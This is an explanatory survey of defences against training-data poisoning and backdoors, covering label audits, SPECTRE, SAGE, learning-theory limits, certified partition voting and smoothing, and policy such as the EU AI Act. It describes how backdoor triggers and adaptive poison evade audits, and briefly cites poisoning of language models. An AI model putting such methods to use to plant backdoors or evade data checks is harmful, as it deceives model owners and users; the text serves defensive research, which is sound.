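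In their CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 poisoned images, or 5% of a class, were enough to create a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. A new network trained after the deletions misclassified triggered images at nearly the same rate as a network trained on clean data. The method did not work on raw pixels.

The direction of greatest variation doesn't always separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose the embeddings of a class's clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 10% of the class is poison, shifted by 6 in the narrower direction. The shift raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 4.2, but the variance in the wider direction is 100, so the method uses the wider direction and misses the shift.

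*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with robust statistics. It estimates the mean and variation of the clean examples using methods that a minority of poisoned examples can't change much, then rescales the embeddings so that clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example, this rescaling, called whitening, changes the variances to 1 and about 4.2, so the poisoned direction stands out.

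SPECTRE then gives each example a QUE (quantum entropy) score. With the notation of *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) slightly simplified, it is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(β(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here h is the example's whitened embedding, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened embeddings in the class, I is the covariance that clean data should have, and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. When β = 0, every direction counts equally, and the score depends only on the distance from the centre. As β grows, directions with too much variance count for more. As β approaches infinity, only the direction with the largest variance counts, and the formula becomes the spectral-signature score on whitened data.

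Later backdoors have escaped both methods. In *WaNet* (2021), the trigger is a slight warping of the image, and the poisoned images left no spectral signature that an owner could use to remove them. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE worked on some datasets and failed on others.

### The same audit in four feature spaces

Dey and Islam tested audits against FLIP, the attack in which Jha and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing only labels. They flipped 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. They used the wave trigger, and the victim's network was a ResNet-32. One version of the attack was meant to make the network classify trucks with the trigger as deer, and another was meant to make it classify dogs with the trigger as cats.

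To find out how much the feature space matters, they computed the same scores for the same labels in different spaces. One was the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels. Two others came from a smaller and a larger version of DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels. They froze both versions, so the poisoned labels could not affect the embeddings. As a control, they also trained a ResNet-32 on the correct labels. An owner with correct labels wouldn't need an audit, but the control shows whether the features of a network trained on labels are bad for finding corrupted examples in general, or only when the labels are poisoned.

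One measure of detection was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For dogs and cats, the neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.546 in the poisoned network, 0.967 in the smaller DINOv2, and 0.995 in the control.

The table reports AUPRC, a stricter measure. It is roughly the average share of real flips among the flagged examples as the owner moves down the ranking. Random guessing would score about 0.03.

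| Feature space | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Prototypes, truck to deer | Prototypes, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, smaller | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Control (correct labels) | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The poisoned network does badly because training adjusted its embeddings to fit the wrong labels. Dog images mislabelled as cats ended up close to the cat images, so their labels match those of their neighbours. The control uses the same architecture and images, so the poisoned labels must account for nearly all of the difference.

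Using the poisoned network's loss to find flipped labels worked better than using its embeddings, but not well enough to be useful. Catching 90% of the flips this way meant deleting 14,382 correctly labeled examples for the truck-to-deer flip and 29,393 for the dog-to-cat flip. The prototype audit on DINOv2 deleted 69 correctly labeled examples for truck-to-deer and 2,082 for dog-to-cat.

A frozen encoder can make some audits worse. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poison. For dogs and cats, its AUROC within the target class fell from 0.903 with the poisoned network's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's. The method never compares an example with its label, and the separate group it looks for exists mainly because the poisoned network created it. The owner also has to trust the encoder, which an attacker may have tampered with too.

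### What the audits cost and what they leave

Jha and colleagues had tested three defences against FLIP and recommended SPECTRE. Dey and Islam first checked that their own version of SPECTRE worked about as well as the published one, and then compared it with the prototype audit. After each audit they trained a new network on the remaining data. These are averages over three training runs:

| Attack | Audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
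|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

For trucks, SPECTRE and the prototype audit both removed the backdoor almost completely, but SPECTRE deleted a fifth of every class. The prototype audit deleted 6% of the data and brought accuracy close to the 92.6% of a network trained on correct labels. For dogs, the prototype audit left an attack success rate of 24.3%. Some of that is ordinary confusion, because even a network trained on correct labels misclassifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

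In the prototype audit, Dey and Islam counted the images with a neighbour score above 0.5 and deleted that many from the top of the prototype ranking. An owner can choose how many to delete this way without knowing how many labels are wrong.

SPECTRE needs to spread its deletions over the classes because its scores are comparable only within a class. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images with the highest scores in the whole dog-to-cat dataset, 2,372 of them were outside the class that contained nearly all the flips, and SPECTRE caught only 23% of the flips. Deleting the same number of images inside that class would have caught 80%. An owner who knew which class to search could restrict SPECTRE to it and catch 83% of the flips while also deleting 1,739 correct images, which roughly matches the prototype audit on dogs and cats, but an owner wouldn't normally know the class.

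The prototype audit is also faster. The audit and the final training run together took 1.08 times as long as training the network once. SPECTRE took twice as long as a single training run, because the owner has to train a network on the poisoned data before the audit can start.

The audit works less well on dogs because the encoder represents some dog photos much like cat photos. For 265 of the dog photos in CIFAR-10, at least half of the 20 nearest neighbours are cats, so the audit is unlikely to flag one of them if it is labelled "cat". No truck photo has that many deer among its neighbours. Dey and Islam also tried to get cars classified as trucks and cats classified as dogs. These pairs have 72 and 82 ambiguous photos, and the attacks succeeded 24.6% and 24.4% of the time after the audit. The number of ambiguous photos therefore didn't predict how much of the attack would survive, except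 that the audit removed it completely when there were none, which was true of only one pair of classes.

### Why better detection can leave a worse model

Researchers usually compare audits by AUROC, but the owner cares about the model trained afterwards. Dey and Islam ran Confident Learning on the same DINOv2 embeddings and let each audit delete the same 2,728 images from the dog-to-cat dataset:

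| Audit | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0% | 25.7% |

The order by AUROC would lead an owner to choose either of the other audits over prototypes, and the backdoor would then succeed more than twice as often. (The 25.7% comes from this comparison, and the 24.3% above is the average of three runs.)

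AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the owner deletes only the top-ranked images. Suppose one audit ranks 2,000 correctly labelled images above all 1,500 flips, and the other 46,500 correct images below them. A random flip ranks above a random correct image 46,500 / 48,500 = 95.9% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.959. Deleting the top 2,728 images removes 728 flips. Another audit puts 1,353 flips at the very top and scatters the remaining 147 at random among the correct images. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.951, but deleting its top 2,728 images removes at least 1,353 flips.

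AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking and separates these two audits clearly, but it isn't a perfect guide either. An untrimmed version of the prototype audit had a lower AUPRC (0.673) than the trimmed one, yet left a slightly lower attack success rate (23.0%). That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance. The gap between Confident Learning and prototypes is far too large to be explained that way. It was even wider on trucks, where the attack success rate was 51.3% after Confident Learning and 0.2% after the prototype audit, although the prototype audit also had the higher AUROC there.

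Dey and Islam then tested an attacker who knew which audit the owner would use. Against this attacker, the prototype audit found only 1.4% of the dog-to-cat flips, while the neighbour audit found 58.5%. Using a different audit from the one the attacker expected didn't clearly help. In one comparison, the unexpected audit caught 45% of the flips instead of 28%, but the attack success rates afterwards differed by only about two points. Deletion lowered the success rate of either version of the attack by only four or five points. However, the attacker had to weaken the attack to avoid detection, and the success rates after deletion were between 14% and 24%. The attacker in this test was also weaker than a real one could be, so the results are an optimistic estimate of how well the audits work.

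These results come from one preprint that tested one dataset, one network and one budget, and its conclusions are based only on the wave trigger. A second trigger, a small patch, succeeded only 32.4% of the time even without an audit, compared with 99.9% in Jha and colleagues' paper. Dey and Islam put the patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues used all four, so the lower rate doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

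The choice of dataset also favours DINOv2, which was trained on many web photos like those in CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only its embeddings labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On medical scans or satellite images, DINOv2 might separate the classes much less clearly, which would leave the audit little basis for identifying suspect labels. Dey and Islam didn't test this, and they didn't try correcting the suspect labels instead of deleting the images.

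### When the label is correct

A label audit is much less likely to detect clean-label poison. An encoder that the attacker didn't design the poison for will probably place a poisoned photo of a dog near other photos of dogs, so the photo's neighbour and prototype scores will both be low.

The same photo may stand out in the network that the attacker designed it for. A feature collision places the dog's embedding among the fish, so its neighbours have a different label. Deep k-NN, a defence that removes examples whose label differs from the most common one nearby, can therefore detect it, even in a network that is poorly suited to finding flipped labels. In tests reported in *SAGE*, Deep k-NN found an average of 176 of 500 poisoned images made with Bullseye Polytope at one strength, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Removing about a third of the poisoned images was enough,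 presumably because the attack needs many images around the target.

Asking people to check the images is not a reliable substitute. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned inputs whose labels were correct. This also undermines defences that start from a set of examples assumed to be clean, five of which failed in the same study when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

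### Starting from a few confirmed cases

An investigation that confirms some images as clean may also confirm others as poisoned. *SAGE* uses both kinds. On CIFAR-10, it started from 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. That is far too few to train a classifier, so Han, Atefi and colleagues, who developed the method, trained a feature extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. Each remaining image gets the score

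g = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ),

where sⱼ is its similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ, learned along with the extractor, controls how much more the closest images count. The method deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ = 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisoned images and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones. Each poisoned image then counts e^(13 × 0.3) ≈ 49 times as much as a clean one, and the score is 98.8 / (98.8 + 20) ≈ 0.83. If the similarity to the poisoned images were 0.7, the score would be 0.27 and the image would stay in the training set.

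SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images when tested against three attacks that target a single photo, including feature collisions and Bullseye Polytope. It deleted between 769 and 995 images in total, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. EPIC, a defence that needs no verified examples, deleted between 9,000 and 20,000 images.

The results for one of these attacks, gradient matching, are hard to interpret. At the lowest strength, Deep k-NN deleted only 205 images, 19 of them poisoned, yet the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10% and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Deleting 0.4% of the data shouldn't lower accuracy by five points. SAGE's accuracy fell by about as much in the same test, so the training may have differed in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack.

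SAGE was less successful against four clean-label backdoors, each of which poisoned 1% of the training set. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 90% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 56% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 76% | 7% |

FLARE, which looks for abnormal activations in every layer of a network, had the lowest attack success rates for three of the four attacks in the full comparison. But it deleted so much data that clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. With SAGE, clean accuracy stayed above 92%.

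SAGE depends on which examples the owner has verified. When the clean ones were drawn at random instead of two per class, it deleted several times as many clean images by mistake. The owner must also have already found at least a couple of poisoned images, and those only help to find others like them. If two attackers had poisoned the same dataset in different ways, two confirmed cases from one might not help to find the other's images. An attacker could also make the poisoned images less similar to one another. Han and colleagues name this as a threat to their main assumption but didn't test it. They also didn't test what happens if a poisoned image is mistakenly verified as clean.

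### Measuring the harm directly

An owner can measure how an example affects the model instead of judging whether it looks suspicious. Rejection on negative impact trains the model with and without the example, compares accuracy on a trusted validation set, and discards the example if it lowers accuracy. Unlike SAGE, this method doesn't need any examples already confirmed as poisoned. It can also work on correctly labelled inputs, such as a message stuffed with a whole dictionary, which noticeably damages a spam filter even though its label is correct.

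Paudice and colleagues note that the method scales poorly. A simple spam filter trains in moments, but Dey and Islam's network took about 56 minutes to train. Retraining it once for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would take more than five years on the same hardware. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how the trained weights would shift if an example counted for slightly more or less. The attack on LASSO estimated the effect of changing a poisoned file in much the same way. According to Goldblum and colleagues, these estimates work well for flagging possible label errors for people to check.

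The choice of validation set limits what either version can find. If an attacker flips the labels of 30 refund scams, removing one of them may not change any prediction, because the filter still learns the same thing from the other 29. Backdoors and attacks on a particular email hardly affect validation accuracy. The method therefore works best against availability attacks in which single examples do measurable damage.

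### Poison designed to pass the filter

Many older filters remove outliers, such as examples far from the average of their class. At best, these filters guarantee that any single example with a large effect on the model will look like an outlier. The guarantee is much weaker for many examples that each have a small effect. An attacker who only flips labels can also leave the inputs looking ordinary. Paudice and colleagues report that an earlier outlier filter gave limited protection against label flips, although it had worked against other poisoning attacks.

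Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed their attack on the Enron spam filter to evade such defences. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attack places poisoned inputs close together, so that they don't look isolated, and searches for the most damaging inputs within the defences' limits. This is how it still raised the test error so sharply after the defences had run. The owner could tighten the limits, but that would also remove unusual, uncorrupted messages from the training set.

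## Proven limits, certificates and control over who can write data

An attacker who knows which filter a dataset's owner uses can often design poison that passes it. A mathematical proof avoids this weakness because it covers every attack within a stated budget, including ones not yet invented. Some proofs show how much corruption is enough to defeat every possible learner. Others, called certificates, guarantee that no attack within the budget would change a particular prediction.

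### Three models of noise

Learning theory treats corruption as noise with a rate η, the expected share of corrupted examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that involve an adversary. The table compares them with the older model of random label flips.

| Noise | Who chooses the examples | What changes |
|---|---|---|
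| Random classification noise | Chance | The label flips and the input stays the same |
| Malicious noise | Chance | The adversary replaces the input and the label with anything they like |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing the whole dataset | The adversary replaces the input and the label with anything they like |

A spammer resembles the malicious adversary, because they control their own messages but can't choose which of other people's messages to overwrite. An insider with access to the database resembles the nasty adversary.

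Random flips are the easiest to tolerate. If there are two labels and a model is wrong on a share e of clean inputs, it disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

As long as the noise rate η is below one half, the most accurate model also disagrees with the fewest labels. At 40% noise, a perfect model disagrees with 40% of the labels and a model with 5% error disagrees with 41%, so the owner needs many examples to tell them apart. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, about d / (ε(½ − η)²) examples are enough to reach error ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d measures how flexible the family of models is. Going from 10% noise to 40% therefore takes 16 times as much data to reach the same error. At one half, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, so more data doesn't help.

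### Where malicious noise becomes unbeatable

Extra data can't overcome malicious noise in the same way. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved limits using the method of induced distributions, in which the adversary chooses examples so that two different labeling rules produce the same data.

Suppose 5% of honest mail consists of identical refund offers. Rule A classes these offers as spam and rule B classes them as legitimate, but the two rules agree on all other mail. A provider receives 10,000 honest messages and 500 from an adversary. If rule A is true, the honest mail contains 500 refund offers labelled "spam", and the adversary adds 500 labelled "legitimate". If rule B is true, the labels are swapped. Either way, the provider sees 500 refund offers with each label and cannot tell which rule is true. Whichever label its filter gives refund offers, it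 will misclassify 5% of honest mail if the other rule is true.

The adversary wrote 500 of the 10,500 messages, or about 4.8%. In general, the two cases look the same when η = (1 − η)ε, so no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the rate reaches

η = ε / (1 + ε).

A nasty adversary needs to corrupt even less of the data. In a set of 10,000 honest messages, they can flip the labels of 250 of the 500 refund offers, which is 2.5% of the data. According to Blanc and colleagues, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. At a noise rate η of 3%, these limits are 3.1% and 6%. Both apply to models that always give the same answer to the same input, and models that randomise their answers can do somewhat better.

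These limits describe the worst case. Mahloujifar et al. (2018) point out that Kearns and Li's impossibility proof relies on a carefully chosen distribution of inputs. Real datasets can be much harder to corrupt, like the digit tasks on which 3% poison did little damage. Staying below the limit also doesn't protect any particular input, because the limit concerns average error.

### Does choosing the examples help the adversary?

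A learner with unlimited computing time can try every model in the family and keep the one that agrees with the most labels. This holds the error to a small multiple of η against either adversary. Blanc and colleagues studied the case where the learner must also run in a reasonable time.

If the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. Any efficient method with error ε under malicious noise can provably be turned into one with an error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate η. At 3% noise, the lowest possible error under malicious noise is 3.1%, and the conversion gives 6% under nasty noise, which is the lowest possible there.

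If the distribution is fixed in advance, the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient learners can tolerate can differ by any factor. For a factor of 100, for example, there is a problem that an efficient learner can solve at some rate of malicious noise, while no efficient learner can reach 51% accuracy at a hundredth of that rate of nasty noise. The proof uses a standard cryptographic assumption and an artificial problem, so it isn't evidence that spam filters behave this way. The gap arises partly because a learner that finds the same input with both labels can infer that a malicious adversary wrote at least one of the two examples. For methods that ignore such contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to about a factor of two.

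### Certificates by partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify individual predictions by limiting how far each training example can reach:

1. The owner calculates a number from each example's content and uses it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. The owner trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on a new input, and the most common answer wins.

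Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 40 to 10 that a message is spam. Adding or removing a training example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. After 14 such changes, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and spam still wins. A fifteenth could make it 25 to 25, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. The prediction is therefore safe against up to 14 added or removed examples under any tie rule.

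Altering an existing example counts as two changes because the new version may land in a different part, so the same vote withstands only seven arbitrary alterations. If the owner assigns examples to parts by their inputs alone, an example stays in its part when its label is flipped, and the vote withstands 14 flips.

The owner can calculate the certificate without a clean dataset because it covers every dataset within 14 changes of the one they received. If the attacker made no more than 14 changes, the clean dataset is among them. The certificate then guarantees that the poisoning didn't change the model's answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

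Nothing else may carry an attacker's influence from one part to another. If the owner assigned examples by their position in a list, one insertion could move all the later ones to different parts. Transforms fitted to the whole training set create the same problem, because one record could affect every model. Levine and Feizi had to correct some existing code that computed its normalisation constants this way, and a shared TF-IDF weighting would also break the guarantee.

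Certificates lower accuracy because each model learns from a small share of the data. In the table, the certified budget is the number of changes at which half of all test images still get a correct and certified answer.

| Dataset | Attacker can | Parts | Certified budget | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove examples | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | Flip labels | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |
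| German traffic signs | Add or remove examples | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | Flip labels | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove examples | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove examples | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2, so certifying against a large budget requires many parts. But when Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts of about 50 images, the models averaged only 23% accuracy, and fewer than half of the test images could be certified against even one addition or removal.

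Label flips are easier to withstand because this version of the method assumes that the attacker can't change the inputs. The owner can therefore train one encoder on all the images without labels, and divide only the labels among the models. In an extreme case, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, Levine and Feizi certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Presumably the two digits separate so well without labels that the labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

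*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition voting by using each example in several models in a structured way, which gives larger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the tolerable amount of poison depends on how many clean examples a learner needs to make an accurate prediction. If that is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The conjecture also suggests that better encoders, which reduce the number of examples a model needs, may enlarge certificates more than better voting schemes would.

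### Smoothing over labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses random label flips to defend against flips chosen by an attacker. For each test input, the smoothed classifier gives the answer that would win a vote among classifiers trained on every possible pattern of label flips. Each vote is weighted by the probability of its pattern when each training label is flipped with probability q. An attacker who flips a few labels changes those probabilities only slightly, so the winner stays the same if its margin is large enough.

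With two classes, if the winner has a share p of the vote, the prediction withstands r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q / (1 − q))).

For q = 0.3, a 99% share certifies 4 flips and a 99.9999% share certifies 18. Certifying hundreds of flips would require a losing share too small to measure by retraining. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. They can then bound, without sampling, how often random flips would push that sum across the threshold.

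They tested the method on 900 photos of dogs and 900 of fish. Against an undefended model, an attacker targeting one test photo at a time could change more than 99% of the predictions, with at most 23 label flips for each. The smoothed classifier labeled 81.3% of the test photos correctly with a guarantee that 23 flips could not change the prediction. On CIFAR-10, it certified half of the test images against 175 flips; partition voting later certified half against more than twice as many. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, its clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

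### Exact certificates

The guarantees from partition voting and smoothing can underestimate how much corruption a model withstands. The voting guarantee, for example, is calculated as if one bad example always changed the vote of the model trained on it. An exact certificate gives the true maximum number of label flips that a prediction can withstand.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, derived the first exact certificate against label poisoning for neural networks. They simplify the two-level problem of finding the worst label flips by using the known result that an extremely wide network trained with the hinge loss behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. An SVM has finished training exactly when a set of equations and inequalities holds. They replace the training run with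 these conditions and rewrite the remaining products of variables as linear constraints. A standard solver can then either find a set of flips that changes the prediction or prove that there is none.

The solver can take exponentially long, so the method handles only a few hundred labelled examples. That is enough for many graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network from their connections and often learn from few labels. On Karate Club, a small social network, flipping one label reduced such a model's accuracy by 50%.

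*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10 by restricting the SVM's weights so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever its label. With two classes, the prediction is then the sign of Σ yᵢQᵢ, where Qᵢ is the kernel's measure of similarity between the test input and training example i. If the terms of this sum are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the total is 1.3. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the attacker should start with the largest. The first flip lowers the total to 0.3 and the second to −0.5, so changing the prediction takes two flips.

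For a single model on CIFAR-10, some certificates reached 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined exact certificates with partition voting. In one setting, the median certificate was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. Ordinary partition voting with 10 parts could never certify more than five flips. These medians include only correctly classified images, so they aren't directly comparable with the budgets in the table above.

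The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks they are approximate, and the approximation improves with width. The CIFAR-10 network also had only one hidden layer, with no non-linear activation, on top of an encoder trained without labels. Its decision boundaries can only be linear in the encoder's features, so the result provides little evidence about whether a deep network trained from scratch can be certified.

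Another approach is to certify the training process itself, as *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that one method of this kind, which bounds how far poisoned data could move the weights, gives useless guarantees after a few training iterations. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* claims to provide the first general framework for exactly certifying unmodified training.

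### Certified budgets and published attacks

The best of Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 budgets fall on both sides of what attackers have needed on the same dataset:

| Attack | Attacker changes | Examples | Attack success rate | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Images | 20 | 95.7% | 9 |
| Feature collisions | Images | 50 | About 60% | 9 |
| GCB | Labels | 50 | 98.5% | 392 |
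| FLIP, corner patches | Labels | 300 | 95% | 392 |
| FLIP, wave | Labels | 1,000 | 99.4% | 392 |

The comparison is rougher for images than it appears in the table. Checkerboard alters existing images, and each alteration counts as two changes, so its 20 alterations count as 40. The certified budget of 9 changes covers only four alterations. For label flips, the budget exceeds what GCB and the weaker version of FLIP used.

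*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that partition voting covers backdoors that depend on poisoned training data. However, the owner needs a certificate for the triggered input. Levine and Feizi measured ordinary test images, and the votes on triggered ones might be closer. All the attacks in the table were against a single undefended network, and a budget of 9 doesn't mean that a tenth change would succeed against 50 models.

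Language models show a similar gap. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies that a model won't produce a chosen harmful phrase, and over 90% of its certificates hold against an attacker with a budget of nine examples. The paper also cites attacks that degraded a model's outputs with fewer than 100 poisoned samples.

### Limiting what one person can write

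An owner can also reduce the number of examples an attacker can change. If each account may label at most 20 items, an attacker needs 20 accounts to exceed a budget of 392 flips, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

Partition voting could divide the data by contributor. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows that the guarantee works for any kind of object, as long as corrupting one object affects only one part. The proof implies that if an owner put everything from one contributor into the same part, a 40 to 10 vote would withstand 14 corrupt contributors, no matter how many examples each had submitted. However, this would make the parts uneven, and an attacker with 15 accounts could still change the result.

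The crowdsourcing experiments indirectly support limiting how many answers each contributor can give. In SubPac's attack on the RTE dataset, five malicious workers gave 2,000 answers, or 20% of the total. A cap of 50 per account would have left them with 250, or about 3%. However, a few honest workers often supply most of a dataset's labels, so a strict cap would also slow labeling. The same experiments more strongly support hiding workers' answers from one another.

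Content hashes protect files after someone has approved them, but checking them also discards many harmless images. For labels, the owner can keep signed records. Each time an annotator submits an answer, software combines the item's hash, the label, the annotator's identity and the time, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change. An insider who edited the final labels, as FLIP requires, would need the signing key as well as access to the database to avoid detection. The owner can also use the records to find everything that a suspect account labelled. The records don't prove that a label was correct when it was submitted, and a dishonest annotator's answers also get valid signatures.

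Separating labelling from review prevents people from approving their own work. If an attacker controls 20% of the accounts and the platform assigns both jobs at random, the attacker labels 20% of the items but both labels and reviews only about 4%. The attacker's wrong labels are accepted only within that 4% if honest reviewers catch all the others. Reviewers are more likely to catch wrong labels if they choose their own label before seeing the first annotator's.

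Fitting transforms only on trusted data prevents attackers from changing other people's features, because the attackers' records no longer affect the transform's settings. In the min–max example, if the owner takes the minimum and maximum from verified records and clips values outside that range, the fake record of 1,020 becomes 1 and doesn't change the scaled values of honest records. However, trusted settings go out of date, for instance when new merchants appear that aren't in the verified records.

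Signed records, separate review and trusted transforms are sensible engineering advice, but no experiment described here has measured how much they reduce poisoning in a working pipeline. By contrast, the certificates have proofs, and the hash check has a measured drawback.

### Official guidance and law

Governments mostly recommend such controls without saying how much poisoned data a system should withstand. Vassilev and colleagues describe NIST's AI 100-2 E2025 as voluntary guidance. It describes mitigations and their limitations but doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

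In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The best practices it recommends include tracking where data come from, checking files with cryptographic hashes, signing revisions and restricting access. It does not measure how well these practices work.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean training data, and to keep it as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires suitable measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Neither article specifies how much poisoning a model must withstand, so a provider could comply without any certificate.

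These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary spam filter falls into neither group.
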